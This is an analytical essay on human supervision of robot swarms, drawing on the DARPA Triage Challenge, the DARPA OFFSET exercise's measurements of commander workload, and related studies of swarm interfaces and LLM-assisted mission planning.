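DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* lists the DARPA Triage Challenge final as taking place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, won the grand prize of $1.5 million. Violante's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (2026) describes the scenario as a tornado that had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some sat slumped in cars, and the rest lay on the ground or walked around asking for help.

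RoboScout used custom-built drones and three Spot robots. Drones and ground robots can divide this kind of work well. The University of Pennsylvania's *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge* describes a system in which drones find casualties from above, and ground robots then measure vital signs and look for injuries. The ground robots don't have to search the whole area, but they depend on the drones. If a drone misses somebody, a ground robot may have no reason to go to that person.

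RoboScout's win shows that a team can build an air and ground system that works well enough, with a crew of at most six, to beat strong rivals. It does not establish how many robots one person can manage, because RoboScout could have had up to six people, and calculating fan-out would also require the number of drones in use and the time each crew member spent watching or controlling them.

The championship result is weaker evidence that RoboScout's system was the best, because the two finalists had only one run each in that round and results can change a great deal from one run to the next. In the 2025 event, DARPA scored two runs with different scenarios. Team DART had the highest score in one, with 536 points, but came fourth in the other, with 192. RoboScout came second overall that year and had also done well in 2024, so its success did not depend on a single lucky run.

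### Whether the medics saved more people

The team lanes come closer to measuring rescues than most experiments with robot teams, because medics have to reach the casualties in time. The medics started ten minutes after the robots, and from then on severely injured casualties could "die" if nobody treated them.

Ranking casualties by urgency can matter more than finding them all quickly. Suppose 12 of the 54 casualties urgently need treatment, and the medics have time to treat 15 people. If they treated people in no particular order, they would reach about three of the 12 on average. With a correct ranking, they could reach all 12. A few robots that rank casualties accurately might save more lives than a large team that only marks casualties' locations.

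The share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time made up only 20% of the main score. Speed in finding casualties and speed in sorting them counted for 25% each, and two measures of evacuation for 15% each. The autonomy bonus was worth as many points as treating three quarters of the severely injured casualties. A team could therefore beat another whose medics had treated more people. The score also didn't subtract the casualties whom medics would have reached without robots. Measuring what the robots added would require running the same course with and without them, ideally with different medics of similar skill.

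### People outside the crew

The limit of six crew did not count several people needed to operate the robots. Drone pilots were unlikely to see the whole course from their tent, so they relied on DARPA's spotters to watch the aircraft. DARPA's staff also had their own emergency stop for the ground robots. If a full team of ten robots needed four spotters and one person at the emergency stop, the ratio would rise from 0.6 to 1.1 people per robot. Reading the robots' reports also takes some of the medics' time.

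The crew of six also had to handle batteries and repairs. Runs lasted about half an hour at most, so the same people could do these jobs alongside their others, but over a rescuer's 12-hour shift the team would need relief crews.

The contests also allowed much more preparation than a rescue does. RoboScout's leader, Derek Paley, said in the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* that the team staged its own mass-casualty exercises before each event because there were "a million ways for a complex system like this to break". In the Brisbane trial, the system was too difficult for less experienced staff to lead a mission. A fire service that bought the same robots would have to train its own people to the level of the experienced staff, or bring the engineers and count them in the crew.

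## One commander and a hundred robots

The Triage Challenge allowed each team up to ten robots, but Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise 100. Their swarm mixed drones and ground vehicles of several models.

Their evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that tested large groups of cheap robots for urban combat. Its last field exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in a mock town about 305 metres across with some 45 buildings. Raytheon BBN led one team, CCAST, which included Adams and colleagues, and Northrop Grumman led the other.

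The robots had to gather clues, locate a "high-value target" and secure it. DARPA used AprilTags, printed patterns that a camera reads much like a barcode, to mark everything the robots had to find. Some tags stood for bombs or enemies that could "neutralise" a robot by radio, stopping its mission until a "medic" revived it.

### Orders for groups

The CCAST robots were small quadcopters and wheeled rovers that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. One person, the swarm commander, directed them from a room with no view of them. A virtual-reality headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn and resize. Pointing at a robot brought up its type, battery level, route and current job.

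Before each mission, the team wrote a plan and tested it in a simulator. The plan consisted of tactics, ready-made jobs such as surveying a building from outside or exploring its interior. The commander could start a whole phase of the plan with a few signals. In the first phase, robots usually spread out across the town to collect information, and later phases were based on what they found.

The commander could also create new tactics during the mission. The commander could assign robots to each tactic in three ways: name each robot, name a group, or let software choose nearby robots with the right equipment. With the third option, the commander could point at a building and order a survey without selecting a single drone.

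The robots then planned their own routes. Drones flew back to the launch area when they finished, while rovers waited where they were. If a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its job. Robots with the same tactic appeared in the same colour, and the commander could treat them as one group. On 16 November, a plan with eight tactics was meant to launch 91 real robots, an average of 11 per tactic.

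With this kind of control, the commander's work depends mainly on how many tactics the mission needs. Individual robots add work only when they have problems that the software can't solve. A simple estimate is

share of time busy = *T* × *t* + *N* × *p* × *s*,

where *T* is the number of tactics per hour and *t* is the time each takes, in hours. *N* is the number of robots, *p* is the number of problems per robot per hour that reach the commander, and *s* is the time each problem takes.

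Suppose a commander gives 18 tactics an hour and spends one minute on each. That takes 30% of the commander's time, however many robots carry them out. If each of 90 robots has one problem an hour and the software solves 90% of these, nine reach the commander. At a minute each, they add 15%, for a total of 45%. With 180 robots and the same number of tactics, the total rises only to 60%. But if the software solves only half the problems, the total for 90 robots is 105%, which is too much for one person.

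### How the team measured workload

Two commanders took turns. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017, and used the interface three to eight hours a week. Each wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A noise meter stood on the table.

Neural networks used these readings to estimate four of the five parts of the workload: thinking, listening, speaking and physical effort. The fifth was visual. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined all five into an overall score. Adams and colleagues counted a score of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

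They couldn't measure visual workload because their eye tracker did not fit with the headset. Instead, they used an average from a model of a different job, in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. They did the same for speech when the microphone data were missing. The overall score was

workload = 100 × (measured parts + averages for missing parts) / 70.4,

where 70.4 is the highest raw score in that model.

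A fixed average can't rise when the commander is searching a crowded map, so the score may have missed some overload. One commander thought visual work contributed most to the load. But stress probably inflated the estimates of physical effort, because it raises heart and breathing rates. The noise meter also malfunctioned in every shift, and the team filled the gaps with random values around the average. The scores are therefore more useful for showing when workload rose than for judging how much capacity a commander had left.

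Adams and colleagues write in their abstract that the commander's workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Their full text reports overload in 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates. The correct share is 3.1%, because they divided the 377 overload estimates by the 11,804 normal ones instead of by the total. At five seconds each, the overload estimates add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours.

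Both descriptions are fair. Overload was brief, but it occurred in eight of the 12 measured shifts, and even a short overload matters if a robot needs help then. The thousands of estimates come from only two people.

### Overload did not follow the size of the swarm

The table shows the robots assigned to each measured shift and the share of estimates in overload, calculated from the counts in the paper. Rain kept the team in a hotel conference room on 11 November, so all the robots that day were virtual.

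| Shift | Commander | Real robots | Virtual robots | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 13:00 | 1 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 Nov, 15:00 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 | 2 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 11 Nov, 18:00 | 1 | 0 | 17, then 93 | 0% |
| 12 Nov | 2 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 Nov | 1 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 Nov | 1 | 93, then 0 | 118, then 80 | 0.5% |
| 16 Nov | 2 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | 2 | 118 planned, later 81 | 30 to 125 | 6.1% |
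| 17 Nov, 14:00 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | 2 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, 13:30 | Both (1 measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

Commander 1 was overloaded most often during the shift with 26 virtual robots and hardly at all on the day with 93 real ones. Adams and colleagues do not explain the workload peaks in the 26-robot shift, but the number of robots can't have been the main cause.

The table also shows that no commander working alone had 100 real robots active in a measured shift. On 17 November, communication failures kept nearly all of the 118 planned robots on the ground. On 16 November, 74 of the 91 real robots set off in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. After the team added 30 virtual robots, the commander deployed 103 different robots, real and virtual, though not necessarily at the same time. The shift with 140 real robots had two commanders.

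Virtual robots are easier to manage because they never block one another and always carry out their orders. An earlier exercise had a single commander for up to 50 drones and 60 rovers, but the team measured workload only at Fort Campbell. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports that the other team had one operator control 174 vehicles at Fort Campbell.

### What caused the peaks

Important visitors watched the first 35 minutes on 16 November, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. Launching them together caused a traffic jam. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) also identifies the cramped launch area as a constraint on deploying larger swarms. The commander usually gives blocked robots time to find their own way out, but this time issued new tactics early.

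During the visit, 16.2% of the estimates indicated overload, compared with 4.7% afterwards. The highest score of any shift came seven minutes after the start, when the commander was trying to work out which drones were still blocked and whether those flying back had finished their jobs or been neutralised. Stress may have raised the score, since the commander had rated their stress at the maximum before the shift.

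The next day had gusts of 28 miles per hour, and the mobile network that linked the commander to the robots failed repeatedly. The commander was overloaded for 4 minutes 15 seconds, the longest stretch of the exercise, while trying to get orders through to just 30 virtual robots. Later in that shift, with more than 100 virtual robots at work, the commander's workload rose but mostly stayed in the normal range.

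When real drones took off, some fell from the sky, probably because of the wind. For the first few minutes, the commander's map did not show where the robots were, and colleagues were asking for the drones to come back.

In interviews, both commanders said that choosing robots one by one increased their workload. Commander 1 felt "red lined" when the automatic selection of robots was unreliable. At one point the software mixed real and virtual drones, and a wrong selection could have launched a real one near the safety crew. Talking to teammates also took effort, because the commander had to turn away from the map and then refocus on it.

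In the shift that two commanders shared, commander 1 felt the workload was lighter, but commander 2 felt it was heavier because the two of them had to tell each other what they were doing and work out whose orders had caused what.

### From printed tags to hidden survivors

The tags removed much of the work that limited operators in the simulated rescue missions. A robot read the number on a tag, software looked up what it stood for, and an icon appeared on the commander's map, so nobody had to decide whether a grey shape was a hand or a piece of plaster. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more error-prone recognition software could raise the commander's workload, and that even a few live video feeds probably would. In earlier exercises, they had found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost contact.

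If 50 drones each send one doubtful picture every ten minutes, the commander receives 300 pictures an hour. At ten seconds each, checking them takes 50 minutes, which leaves ten minutes for everything else. Giving orders to groups of drones doesn't reduce this work, because each picture needs its own decision.

The town's streets and buildings were also intact, and the team had a detailed model of the town before the mission. The robots had to avoid kerbs, trees and power lines, but they did not have to crawl through rubble. After an earthquake, an old map might show streets that are now blocked or buildings that have collapsed. The robots also lost all contact with the commander when they went inside buildings.

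Many people supported the commander. They changed drone batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and watched for danger in the field. One walked through the launch area with a device that revived neutralised drones. Another person ran the software that passed on the orders, and the team leader sometimes told the commander which tactics to issue. Instead of reviving drones, a rescue team would have to retrieve stuck robots, which could take far longer.

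Adams and colleagues do not give the size of this crew, but Northrop Grumman lists its own crew in its paper. It had an operator, a commander, an engineer who monitored the robots, a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff. That makes 12 or 13 people for 174 vehicles, or about 0.07 people per robot, far below the two or three per robot at real disasters. Still, each person accounts for only 13 or 14 vehicles.

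Northrop Grumman's team also tested a hangar that stored, charged and launched drones automatically. It could reduce the need for people to change batteries, but it had only two landing pads, so it was better suited to keeping a few drones in continuous use than to launching a large swarm at once.

Adams and colleagues answer such doubts mainly by noting that trained commanders completed real missions outdoors. Shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, in wind and cold, with equipment failures that a laboratory study would not have planned. These missions are better evidence than a simulator can provide that one expert can keep a large mixed swarm moving. But the paper reports workload in detail without giving the number of tags found, so it can't show whether a larger swarm searched better. The disaster uses it names, inspecting infrastructure and tracking wildfires, are closer to what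 the swarm did than searching rubble is. In an Oregon State University news release, Adams called the research a first step and said it did not show that "everything is OK".

### Many robots or a few groups

Fan-out counts robots that each need separate attention. By that count, the commander on 16 November had 91 real robots, but counting by tactics gives eight groups at the start. Eight was also the best team size in the Pittsburgh simulations, where people had to direct each robot. The group count better reflects the commander's work until the commander has to free blocked drones or select robots by name.

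*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal called scale invariance, in which an operator can manage a swarm of any size because the display and controls hide the individual robots. The paper notes that operators often still need to see single robots, for example to find a fault.

Hunt and colleagues ran their own experiment on how well people keep track of individual drones. Thirty-four people watched short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and had to name the colour of one that disappeared. They tended to report a higher workload after the swarm had shrunk by two drones than when it had been at the smaller size all along. After small increases, they tended to report a lower workload than when the swarm had been at the larger size all along. This pattern did not hold for changes of eight or more, but accuracy fell after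 increases of that size. A commander whose robots drop out one by one may therefore feel little relief at first. However, the participants only watched the drones, and Hunt and colleagues expect software to do most of the tracking in practice.

In the drone inspection study by Xu and colleagues, pilots' average workload on a ten-point scale was 4.2 with five drones, 5.8 with ten and 6.3 with 15. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones, for example by the building they were inspecting, so that the pilot could monitor and control each group as a unit. Xu and colleagues warn that this is difficult when drones in one group are in different states, such as when one has a low battery and another has lost its satellite signal.

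An operator can also control a group through one of its members. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people steered a swarm through a helper robot, an approach based on shepherding. Their workload averaged 9.66 on a 21-point scale, compared with 11.87 for teleoperation. They still had to watch the swarm's shape and judge when to change commands.

A language model could reduce the work of creating tactics. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested one with ten operators and three simulated drones. The drones mapped a disaster area, looked for heat sources that represented survivors, and relayed radio signals. Operators stated their aims by voice or by marking a picture. The model then wrote a plan, which the operators approved or corrected.

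Operators' workload averaged 28.3 out of 100 with the language model, compared with 71.2 when they wrote the control program by hand. This comparison overstates the language model's advantage, since a rescuer would hardly write code during a search. With human checking, 94% of missions succeeded, compared with 62% without it. An operator can check a plan for three drones fairly quickly, but a plan for a hundred would probably take much longer.
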